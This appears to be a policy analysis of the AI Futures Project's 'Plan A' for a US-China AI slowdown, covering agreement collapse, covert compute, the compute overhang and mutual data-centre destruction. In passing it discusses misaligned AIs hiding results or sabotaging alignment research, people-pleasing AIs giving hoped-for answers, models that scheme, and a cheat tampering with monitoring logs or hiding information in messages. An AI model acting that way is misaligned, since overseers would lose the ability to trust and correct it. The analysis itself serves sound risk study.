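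Some critics think research during a pause can't prepare anyone for this step. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the newsletter writer Decker doubts that a period of alignment research is meaningful. He thinks alignment research is the same as research that makes AI more capable, that it fixes particular bugs, and that people won't discover anything deep without contact with the systems themselves.

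Plan A partly meets this objection, because researchers spend years working with expert-level AI before building anything more capable. If Decker is right, though, they might learn a lot about those systems and still be unprepared for superintelligence. The safest response would be to increase capability slowly after handoff and study each new level, but in the scenario an intelligence explosion soon follows. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while the authors were writing it, would prefer a slower handoff. According to thezvi, so would the authors.

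Handoff might also happen without anyone choosing it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that AI companies would keep scaling until humans were too slow to follow, leaving the AI systems in charge by default. They think it would be safer for people to hand over control deliberately, after measuring the AI's abilities and checking its alignment. Capability ceilings and inspectors make an accidental handoff less likely under Plan A. But by the late 2030s in the scenario, AI does most of the work, including most of the research, and people could come to depend on its decisions well before they formally agree to.

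John Wittle, another critic quoted by thezvi, objected that humans in the scenario treat the AI systems as enemies right up to the end and then expect them to cooperate. Thezvi agrees that keeping this attitude would be a serious mistake and would like more thought about how to cooperate with AI from the start, but he doesn't think this requires a different overall plan. There is little evidence about how such treatment would affect an advanced AI's aims, but the effect matters more than usual here because people would have almost no leverage after handoff.

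### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the 2026 scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen spelled out, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. In a statement quoted by thezvi, he argued that humans working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. Even if people heard that answer, he thinks, they would probably press on.

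Some others are just as doubtful about the science. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, ten years is far too short unless AI researchers are as effective as Kokotajlo hopes.

One reply is that governments don't have to end the pause after ten years and could also switch to Plan S. Soares partly agrees. He can imagine Plan A producing enough evidence to persuade leaders to shut development down, if humanity were especially competent and lucky.

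Whether the reply works depends on whether people know that they have failed.

| | Reviewers approve the next step | Reviewers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is solved | Development continues safely | People wait longer than they need to |
| Alignment is unsolved | AI takeover becomes possible | The pause continues |

The option to extend the pause protects people when alignment is unsolved and reviewers know it. Soares worries that they could wrongly believe it is solved. They would then accept a mistaken safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe enough to build or use, and approve the next step instead of extending the pause. Kokotajlo considers such a mistake the most likely way for Plan A to fail once it is in force.

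A longer pause could even create more chances to approve an unsafe system by mistake. Suppose alignment remains unsolved and each review has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe system. The chance that at least one of five independent reviews would do so is about 67%. Real reviews wouldn't be fully independent, and researchers would learn something between them, so the true figure could be much lower. But the safety of an indefinite pause depends on reviewers continuing to refuse, perhaps for decades, while companies bring them new and more persuasive arguments.

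The plan offers some protection against this by requiring companies to show that their development is safe. One of thezvi's readers objected that this would give opponents of AI a permanent veto, because no evidence would ever satisfy them. Such a veto would mean losing a great deal if alignment had been solved, but it would also keep people safe if it hadn't. No standard of proof can rule out both blocking safe AI and approving unsafe AI.

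Constant contact between the two governments could also make it easier to change course. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), another version of the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares the way the agreement would operate to the coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government talking to one another all the time. If researchers found a serious problem, the two sides could discuss it without waiting for a new treaty conference, though they would still have to agree on what the evidence meant.

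Soares's claim that people would get the wrong answer is stronger if the earlier alignment work has failed. AIs that are honest and competent at research should be able to tell people that current methods won't work. Misaligned AIs might hide this, and AIs trained to please might give people the answer they hoped for. If developers made expert-level AI honest, the main danger would be that people would hear the warning and continue anyway, which is Soares's other claim.

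Whether governments would keep delaying superintelligence if it still looked unsafe is a political judgement, and neither side has much evidence for its view. Governments that had signed a slowdown would already have shown that they could hold back. But they would also have spent years watching AI make their countries richer, and they might worry that the agreement wouldn't last. Leaders who had promised superintelligence by 2040 could find it hard to announce that it wasn't coming.

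Whole brain emulation, which the distillation mentions, might also offer a way forward that doesn't involve trusting AI. It means running a detailed copy of a human mind on a computer. Such minds could work at AI speed and manage the transition themselves. One of the roadmap's authors guesses, with very low confidence, that developing emulation might take three to five years once powerful AI was available, with a huge and well-funded effort. He thinks it almost hopeless in Plan C. On that guess, Plan A's five years with expert-level AI would be just enough. But that AI would have to do much of the work, so people would still need to control it or trust it not to sabotage the project.

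The AI Futures Project accepts that the case for its plan depends on how useful these AI systems are before anyone has solved alignment. A passage quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* recommends Plan S to people who expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI either wouldn't help much with safety early on or would add more danger than it removed.

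## How the agreement could end early or be evaded

Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment takes, but that helps only while both governments keep the agreement. Either could leave openly, or stay in and run a covert AI project that breaches it. Regulators and companies could also gradually stop following the rules while they remain in force on paper.

Everyone would notice a withdrawal at once. Inspectors might take years to find a covert project, and the agreement could erode substantially before anyone agreed that it was happening.

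### Open withdrawal

If an agreement has the same chance h of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts T years is (1 − h)^T. At 3% a year, it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, and at 7% a year, it has a 48% chance. These rates, like the others in the table, are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
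| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 7% | 70% | 48% | 23% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 4% |

The five-year column matters because most of Plan A's alignment research has to wait for expert-level AI in the mid-2030s. An agreement that lasted four years would therefore provide much less than 40% of the benefit of one that lasted ten. At a 7% annual risk of collapse, three agreements in ten would end before the research had properly started.

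Friedman reports that the authors themselves put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at 48%, an estimate this report has only second-hand. The 48% in the table is a chance of survival. A 48% chance of failure leaves a 52% chance of survival, or a constant failure rate of about 6.3% a year. Friedman's summary doesn't separate collapse from impairment. If half of the 48 points were for agreements that survived in a damaged state, the rate of outright collapse would be only about 2.7% a year.

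The risk of a real agreement ending would vary from year to year. Elections and military crises would raise it, and it would also be higher early on, before all the monitoring equipment exists. If the risk were 10% in each of the first three years and 3% in each of the next seven, the agreement would have a 59% chance of lasting all ten years. That chance would be the same if the three high-risk years came last, but the chance of losing the agreement within the first three years would be 9% instead of 27%.

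The Astral Codex Ten essay uses nuclear arms control agreements as precedents. The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow together lasted for decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The essay concludes that an AI agreement would probably fall apart if governments did nothing with it for fifty years, so they should try to finish within a decade or two. The formula supports this conclusion. Even at 3% a year, only about 22% of agreements would last fifty years, and at 6.3% only about 4% would. But a handful of treaties is too few to establish the right rate, and these covered weapons that changed much more slowly than AI does.

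The agreement could collapse if the two countries disagree over who keeps the technological lead. Friedman argues that China would want access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, and that Washington would find these terms the hardest to accept. Beijing would see terms that kept America well ahead as containment. He presents this disagreement mainly as an obstacle to signing, but it could also end a signed agreement, because Plan A changes who is ahead.

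A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Chinese leaders need a deal because they have too little computing power and not enough time for their stronger industry to make up the difference. A ten-year slowdown would give them that time. By the mid-2030s, a Chinese leader might think his country could win a new race, while an American president might regret having given up a lead. Friedman points out that inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as the balance of power changes.

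A country's leaders may also have different interests from the country as a whole. Another participant objected that the plan would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer but might reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign. They would also decide whether to stay in the agreement. They might still prefer it to losing a race, but only as long as they believe they would lose.

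Mutually assured compute destruction should make governments slower to leave the agreement, because they would lose the data centres built since the deal. But it also creates a new way for the agreement to end. A critic of the AI Futures Project warned in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China could gain from both sides losing their AI chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's. An unstable president might also order the destruction.

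The critic contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show whether missiles are in the air. Evidence that a rival has started an intelligence explosion might instead be a report from experts who disagree with one another. Friedman also sees a danger of false alarms, because a government that expects to lose its data centres may feel pressure to act first. The threat of destruction could therefore prevent many deliberate withdrawals but make the agreement more likely to end by accident. No one has estimated which effect is larger.

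### Covert projects

A government could avoid the consequences of leaving the agreement by staying in and cheating. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one participant argued that fear of AI wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat. Two frightened governments would set a lower ceiling on capability, but each could still gain power by secretly going above it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them. The AI Futures Project tries not to rely on this.

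Their main argument is that a secret project would have too few chips. About 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to the Rodriguez and Cox interview. The first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten similarly estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and investigators could trace many of the others through sales records.

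In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that open research had before the deal.

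A reader of that branch worked out that the project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, although open development was about a year away from it when the pause began. The reader asked why that final year of work would take more than ten years, especially when companies elsewhere would be publishing almost everything they learned.

One author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, and a covert project would have far less of it. They accepted that published research could help the project, and said this was one of the main reasons for trying to make AI advance through more chips instead of better algorithms. A covert project could copy a published algorithm but would still need its own data centre. In the scenario, regulators also steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of training tasks and methods that work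 only at large scale.

How well this works depends on how fast the remaining algorithms improve. To make up a 200-fold shortage of chips, the work each chip can do must double between seven and eight times. If published research achieved a doubling every eight months, the secret project could match the open research effort of 2029 after about five years. If regulators halved the rate of improvement, this would take about ten years, and if they cut it to a quarter, about twenty. The eight-month figure is illustrative. The calculation also favours the secret project, because it assumes that every improvement works equally well on a small cluster and that the hidden chips never wear out. Still, even a large advantage in chips might not last much longer than the agreement needs to.

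Some readers would rather stop companies from publishing algorithms. That could keep the algorithms from small groups, but it would do less against the American and Chinese governments, which are the most able to hide a large project. If their inspectors worked inside each other's laboratories, as one reader proposed, both governments would still learn about any breakthrough and could use it secretly. One author also worries that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

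Past smuggling is one check on how many chips might escape the count. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total computing power and more than the scenario's whole covert project has.

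Smuggling makes it harder to trace chips through sales records, because smugglers hide where the chips end up. But 660,000 is only about 0.3% of the 200 million H100-equivalents the scenario expects in 2029, well within the 1.5% that investigators might miss. China could also declare many of these chips, which may sit in ordinary large data centres. The smuggling so far therefore doesn't refute the 1.5% estimate, but smuggling that grew as fast as the world's supply would.

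A secret project of the assumed size would also be hard to hide in one place. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing power, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The secret project would be nearly half that size, and with equally efficient equipment it would draw more than 400 megawatts. Satellites can help find such sites, and the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several ways to monitor future AI agreements. Spreading the chips across many small sites would make them harder to detect, but also harder to use together for training.

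According to the scenario, other governments would very probably detect a project this large even without new technology. It treats detection as more certain in 2040, because by then it includes reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify what AI systems are doing. One author estimates about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would exist in a world that pauses at expert-level AI. They would be useful for questioning officials, but the agreement has to survive several years before they are available.

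The ordinary monitoring equipment isn't ready either. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that many essential systems don't exist, and that core work on inspections, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. He doubts that governments could go from early prototypes to counting nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years. If they were late, the estimated ten-year delay might still be right for the chips in the count, but far more chips could be outside it.

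Secret research might be possible even inside declared data centres, if cheats hid information in apparently innocent messages. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion noted that the plan's own transparency supplement accepts this possibility. The plan sets a target for monitoring computing power of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of it, but gives no comparable figure for how much information a cheat could hide in the monitored channels.

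The benefit of cheating successfully is also disputed. One author thinks a project with 100,000 chips wouldn't provide much strategic advantage under Plan A, although it might under a full shutdown. Under Plan A, other countries would already have powerful AI systems and vastly more computing power. A critic answered that a secretly built, smarter AI could help its owners seize a few per cent of the other countries' data centres, along with some of the robots and drones that the boom had produced. A small initial lead would then be enough, as long as nobody stopped the cheat while it was seizing the equipment.

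### Rules that stop working

New START shows how an agreement can weaken before it ends, because its limits can outlast the means of checking them. *New START's Final Year* (2025), from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, noted that the treaty's monitoring measures had stopped operating while the treaty was still in force. FAS's *The Aftermath* later described a possible arrangement for keeping to the main limits after the treaty expired, but neither the US nor the Russian president had approved it, and it might not include verification.

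The AI rules could become useless even if inspections continued. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined how. India's leading AI company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics start to feel that the model has also become smarter, but standard tests don't show this, and the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work.

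The American regulator in the story has 200 staff, because an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. It is also dealing with complaints about biased models, AI that is too persuasive and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, a European company and two American ones have probably copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody starts a diplomatic fight. A month later, researchers find signs that the method may make models more likely to scheme, and the warning takes another month to reach the president. He then has to persuade other leaders to give up a method their companies already use.

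The commenter concludes that regulators couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would get ahead. He still expects regulation to do some good, because bureaucracy slows companies down and agencies would favour safer methods at least sometimes. He is more confident that governments could control chips, factories and chipmaking machines, because these are physical objects.

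His factor of two is a guess, and an invented story can't test it. The story is still convincing about how erosion would work, because no single step is serious enough to justify a crisis. It would also be hard to ban the Indian company's method in advance, since nobody knew that the training data would make the model more capable. Another commenter argued that arms control took about twenty years to develop real verification for nuclear weapons, which barely changed in the meantime, while AI changes within months, so rules negotiated at that pace would always be written for an older kind of AI.

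In the scenario, superintelligence is about a year away when the pause begins. If the factor of two is right, the rate of algorithmic progress would only halve, which would not turn that year into ten. The rest of the delay would have to come from limiting computing power and stopping AI systems from doing the research. In the illustration above, a factor of two would also let a covert project catch up in about ten years, around the time the agreement's work is supposed to be finished.

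The paper assumes that some algorithmic progress will continue under the agreement. One author told readers that some is fine, and that solving alignment without any is probably impossible. The paper also predicts that transparency will discourage companies from spending heavily on discoveries that competitors can copy immediately. That effect may be small, because researchers often want to publish, and a company that discovers something can still use it first.

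When a podcast host raised the point about publishing, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, reportedly agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. The commenter's story therefore challenges a part of the plan that the rest depends on. The best reply is probably that AI assistants might make a small agency much more effective, but the commenter considered this and doubted that they would fix the agency's dysfunction.

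### Who decides what is allowed

Regulators need to know which methods to prohibit, and two countries may disagree about this. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half an agreement, because it explains in detail how governments would see what companies are doing and how they could destroy one another's data centres, but not how they would decide what to permit.

His main example is a dispute in the scenario, set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while it is in use. This could be very profitable, but developers at that point judge safety by studying a model before they release it, and a model that keeps learning may change afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi eventually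 accepts a ban if America adopts one too.

That dispute ends well, but no rule ensures that it will. The critic says that agreements normally leave governments with fewer things to fight about. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes, so the result doesn't depend entirely on which country is stronger. The plan has no similar procedure, and he asks whether the intention is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He suspects that such a procedure would be hard to add, because two governments with equal votes can deadlock and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

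A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify and thought it had chosen well. The co-author argued that governments able to see one another's research and threaten to destroy compute would still be better placed than governments are today, even if they had to settle each case as it arose. The co-author also invited the critic to propose something better and said the team might return to the question. The reply is persuasive that this agreement would be better than none, but it doesn't show that the agreement would last ten years.

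The missing procedures make both erosion and collapse more likely. If a government discovers a minor violation and its only serious response is to threaten data centres worth trillions of dollars, it will probably let the violation pass. Letting several pass would leave the rule with little force. If the government makes the threat instead, the dispute could end the agreement. Smaller penalties, such as temporarily lowering the offender's share of permitted computing power, would give it an option between ignoring the violation and threatening the data centres.

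Kokotajlo imagines constant contact between officials, which would help them settle minor disputes early, but they would still need a way to resolve the ones they couldn't talk through. Friedman would start with narrower obligations and include outside dispute resolution, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. A withdrawal period would at least give other governments warning before the agreement collapsed.

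The United States and China have only begun to rebuild the contact such an agreement would need. In early September, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the two countries had said they would resume official AI safety talks after a two-year halt. She thought the talks could take place that month.

The decision to resume talks suggests that both governments are willing to talk, but it is weak evidence that they would keep an agreement, because talks don't show how either would behave under binding limits. The two-year halt is slight evidence that contact can lapse. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an earlier joint statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. At that pace, companies in the 2031 dispute could have copied continual learning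 long before the two governments agreed to ban it.

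## Why a broken agreement could leave more danger than none

If the agreement collapsed, anyone who started racing again could use the data centres that companies had spent years building since governments signed it. Computing power that accumulates during a slowdown and would speed up AI progress if the slowdown ended is called a compute overhang.

Kokotajlo thinks a broken agreement should leave the world no worse off than if there had been none, but he assumes governments would probably destroy the extra data centres. Tom Davidson, who raised the problem in comments on a draft of the plan, doubts they would. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with buildings made of dry tinder.

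### How much faster a new race would be

Under Plan A, governments hold back better AI methods from about 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, while companies keep adding chips. Davidson uses growth rates from an AI Futures Project supplement, in which computing power grows about fivefold a year at first, then between 26% and 100% a year from 2034. The world has about 100 times as much computing power by the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040.

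The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold steps, making it 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

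The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate. The last two columns below show what would happen if computing power mattered less.

| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length if each tenfold step gives 5× speed | If it gives 3× | If it gives 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 41 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4.5 days | 23 days |

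Uncertainty about how fast companies add chips matters less. Still using the fivefold estimate, the explosion in 2040 would take about a day and a half at the lowest growth rate in the supplement and about five hours at the highest.

Kokotajlo's description is only slightly milder than Davidson's. He told 80,000 Hours that developers who were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only about a month away by 2033, because more chips would exist by then.

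A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that a year's progress couldn't fit into a day. Some steps take a fixed amount of time, however many chips a project has. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, more chips would let researchers run more experiments at once, but they would still have to wait a week before planning the next round.

Even a little such waiting would greatly lengthen the 2040 estimate. If 5% of the year, about 18 days, consists of steps that nobody can speed up, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The one-day estimate for 2040 is therefore doubtful. The objection is less reassuring about 2033, because a month-long explosion would still be about 11 times faster than the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

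The more research speed depends on computing power, the more dangerous this overhang is and the less dangerous covert projects are. Computing power therefore can't matter so much that covert projects are harmless and also so little that the overhang is harmless. Without help from published discoveries, the scenario's covert project, with its 200-fold shortage of chips, would need about 40 years to do a year of open research if each tenfold difference in computing power changes the speed fivefold, but about five years if it changes the speed twofold.

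*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post, ranks the deal breaking down as the larger and more underrated of these two risks. The arithmetic supports that ranking if the AI Futures Project is right about how much computing power matters.

### Forbidden methods and additional racers

Banned algorithms accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but have to publish them, and governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that a country breaking the agreement could immediately use all the banned algorithms. The figures of 25 and 600 count only computing power, so they leave out the gain from these algorithms.

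The banned methods would also be harder to get rid of than the data centres, because a government can't make researchers everywhere forget a published paper. Even if both countries lost every data centre built since the deal, they would start the new race with better methods than they had in 2030.

The number of possible racers would also grow. Davidson notes that each company or country that caught up under Plan A would eventually have enough chips and knowledge to start a dangerously fast explosion. If each capable project had an independent 1% chance of starting one in a given year (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one did would be about 2% with two projects and about 10% with ten.

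These changes could weaken the agreement before anyone breaks it. A single project that secretly started an intelligence explosion might reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that suspected a rival of planning this would be tempted to start first, even if it preferred that nobody did.

### Why the overhang matters more if the default risk is low

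The harm from the overhang depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson considers someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction. Making the explosion 100 times faster could add at most one percentage point to that risk, so this person has little reason to worry about the overhang and a strong reason to try almost any slowdown.

He then considers someone who puts the risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of computing power to prevent a software-driven explosion. On that view, a broken agreement could do far more damage, because the extra chips might remove the shortage and cause a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

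Companies would presumably have kept building data centres in the world without a deal, so the number of chips in 2040 can't be the whole difference. The deal adds a gap between the chips and the methods that developers are allowed to use on them. Without a deal, chips and methods would improve together, and people would see each improvement before the next. If a deal collapsed, developers could close ten years of that gap at once.

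A commenter on the LessWrong version takes this further. He doesn't think an intelligence explosion is near, because present language models learn deep new skills too slowly. But he thinks their revenue is paying for an enormous stock of chips, which would be available if a human researcher someday found the missing method. He sees the chips as the main danger, so he thinks a plan to build 10,000 times as many addresses the wrong one.

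Kokotajlo is closer to the pessimist in Davidson's comparison, since he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI in the present race. A faster race could therefore add fewer than 50 percentage points to that risk, which is still much more than his 15% for the whole plan. So the authors can't dismiss the overhang by arguing that things are already nearly hopeless, and they have designed much of the agreement around the overhang.

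### Mutually assured compute destruction

One proposed answer to the danger of a broken agreement is mutually assured compute destruction, in which countries agree in advance to make their own data centres easy for a rival to destroy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an earlier version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI.

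The plan gives each side two ways to do this. New American chips would stop running without regular encrypted messages from China, and new Chinese chips would stop without messages from the United States. The countries would also build their new data centres within each other's reach, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

Kokotajlo thinks either method might be enough but recommends both. The messages would let a country disable its rival's chips without violence, but someone might hack or bypass the mechanism. Location is cruder and harder to fake. If the deal broke down, China could seize the American data centres in Mongolia and the United States could seize the Chinese ones in Canada. He expects the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them from the enemy, which would have the same effect.

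The foreign sites are meant to make a world war less likely. If the data centres were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at targets just outside Washington. An attack on data centres in Mongolia would still be very dangerous, but it would kill fewer people and give the American government less reason to retaliate against Chinese cities.

The United States and China would each keep some chips in storage, in amounts that match what they had before the deal. According to Davidson, the United States would hold 80% of this reserve, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%. If everything else were destroyed, a new race would start with roughly the computing power of 2030. The explosion would then be no faster than it would have been in 2030, except for any speedup from improved methods.

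The host countries would have to agree. In a comment collected by thezvi, Kyle Corbitt said he couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres, especially if the Americans had chosen Canada because they could easily attack it. Thezvi didn't consider this an especially hard part of the plan as long as Canada gained enough economically. If Canada refused, Kokotajlo would look for another country. He thinks several would want the role, because a host could ask for part ownership and would gain the power to destroy the chips itself.

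That power would have to be spread carefully. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed that the arrangement would let each of two to five actors trigger a "global compute winter" alone. He preferred this to a system in which a few powers could cut off their enemies and exempt themselves, because whoever triggered the winter would also suffer.

### Noticing a breach in time

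Davidson's first concern is that if inspectors needed several days to detect a breach, the explosion might be over before anyone responded. At his estimated speeds, each day of delay in 2033 would give the cheat as much progress as 25 days would have given in 2030. In 2040, each day would give more progress than a year and a half would have given in 2030.

A rival that responds halfway through an intelligence explosion might still be too late. Davidson describes a cheat that undermines the monitoring, then starts the explosion in secret and keeps copying its best models and discoveries to a safe place. It also prepares to defend its own data centres and attack its rival's. When the rival destroys the cheat's data centres, the cheat still has what it learned and can rebuild from a far better starting point.

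The cheater could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their AI systems to refuse such work, but he admits that this is tricky because the people strengthening the monitoring would need AI to look for the same weaknesses.

Kokotajlo's main reply is research transparency. Logs of the work in research data centres would appear on a public website in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot a suspicious training run at once. Monthly visits by auditors would be far less useful, since in 2033 an entire intelligence explosion could happen between two visits. He also wants to limit how much data can leave a data centre through its only cable, so that a model would be too large to send out.

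These measures address much of the concern about open cheating. They are less effective against someone who has tampered with the logs, which is the first step in the cheating Davidson describes. The limit on the cable would prevent a large model from being sent out, but it might not stop the idea behind a new training method, which could fit into a short document. Through better verification, a government can only learn that a breach has happened, although one reader responding to Forethought's essay thought that good enough verification of computing power would solve most of the problems Davidson raises.

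### Destroying the data centres in time

A government that noticed the breach would then have to act within days or hours. The cheating country could have secretly disabled the mechanism that shuts down its chips. It might also disrupt the rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend its own data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres and from anywhere near the host country.

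Using two methods of destruction helps because a cheat would have to defeat both, but it helps less when more than two countries can race. Suppose Europe catches up and places some of its data centres within American reach and the others within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's computing power. China and Europe could even agree to run an intelligence explosion together, and the United States would be unable to stop it.

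Kokotajlo doesn't have a worked-out answer to this. He expects complicated negotiations over who can destroy what, and he thinks it very plausible that governments would fail to reach a good arrangement. He wants the major powers to have that ability, since otherwise they might not comply with the deal, but he wouldn't want North Korea to have it.

### Being willing to do it

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the data centres but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches a nuclear attack expects one in return. Under the AI agreement, a country can break the rules without destroying anything, while a country that punishes it by destroying its data centres expects to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages countries from enforcing the agreement rather than from breaking it.

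If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to choose between these outcomes.

| China's choice | What happens to the data centres | What happens to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the American data centres | Both countries lose nearly everything built since the deal | A slower race, with China far behind in chips |
| Race as well | Both countries keep them | A very fast race that the United States has already started |

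Destroying the data centres would also weaken China relative to the United States. Davidson puts the 2040 shares of computing power at 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else, so China has more than half as much as the United States. If only the stored chips survived, it would have a tenth as much. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about winning would therefore have a reason to leave the American data centres alone.

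The destruction would have to go far beyond data centres. If chip factories survived, the country that cheated could soon replace what it had lost, and if its robots survived, they could build new factories. Plan A therefore confines American factories and robots to special economic zones that China could destroy, and Chinese ones to zones that the United States could destroy. By the late 2030s, these zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects vastly greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

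Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the losses are meant to be huge. If destruction caused only small losses, countries would threaten it over tariffs and other ordinary disputes. He wants leaders to use it only to prevent something they fear even more, such as a rival gaining superintelligence and taking away their power. For smaller dangers, they would argue, bargain and impose ordinary sanctions.

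This is a good reason to make destruction costly, but it also means that leaders would tolerate some very serious risks. Suppose a government considers losing most of its economy a tenth as bad as AI takeover. It should destroy the data centres only if that would reduce the chance of takeover by more than ten percentage points. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, destroying them would do more economic damage, so the risk would have to be higher before a government acted, and the overhang would also grow over the same years.

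Kokotajlo described a case like this. In it, a new American president who strongly favours AI takes office after some real progress on alignment, and companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck the world economy to stop it, so the Americans go ahead. Kokotajlo said yes when the interviewer asked whether he worried that the intelligence explosion would then take a day instead of a year.

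He still considers this much better than the present situation, because the world would have had several years to study AI and, by assumption, the danger would look too small to justify destroying the data centres. But the danger might be larger than it looks. Leaders would rely on regulators who could be wrong, and a large overhang would leave only days to correct a mistake.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres after a breach without waiting for human approval. A cheat couldn't then count on a frightened president hesitating. But false alarms would become much more dangerous, and governments would have to trust AI with enormous destructive power before they were sure they knew how to align it.

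### More chips or better software

Governments could also avoid the overhang by banning new data centres and chip factories while allowing slow improvements in algorithms. Davidson calls this software scaling. He calls Plan A hardware scaling because it does roughly the reverse.

If an agreement based on software scaling broke down, companies could start building data centres again, but construction would take time. Superintelligence could still arrive fairly soon, because AI might be further advanced than when governments signed, but the race would not start with 10,000 times as many chips already built.

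The main advantage of hardware scaling is that the AI would probably be easier to understand. Today's models write out reasoning that people can read, but future models may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read directly. Neuralese would probably be more efficient, so developers with few chips would have more reason to switch to it. If they had plenty of chips, they could make models more capable by making them larger and keep the readable reasoning.

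Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more misalignment than larger versions of the same kind, because a new design can break the safety methods that worked on the old one. Extra chips would make it easier to use safe methods that need more computing power. If a safe method needed ten times as much, companies could get it from a year or two of growth at the fast rate of the early 2030s. Without new chips, he said, the same requirement would slow them down tenfold.

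Davidson accepts that readability is a big advantage, but he thinks people will eventually need to align neuralese anyway. Under Plan A, they would first use many chips to build very capable, readable AI, hand over to it and let it develop neuralese. The overhang would make it harder to go slowly at every stage, including after the handover. With software scaling, people would develop neuralese with help from less capable AI, but they could pause more easily when something went wrong.

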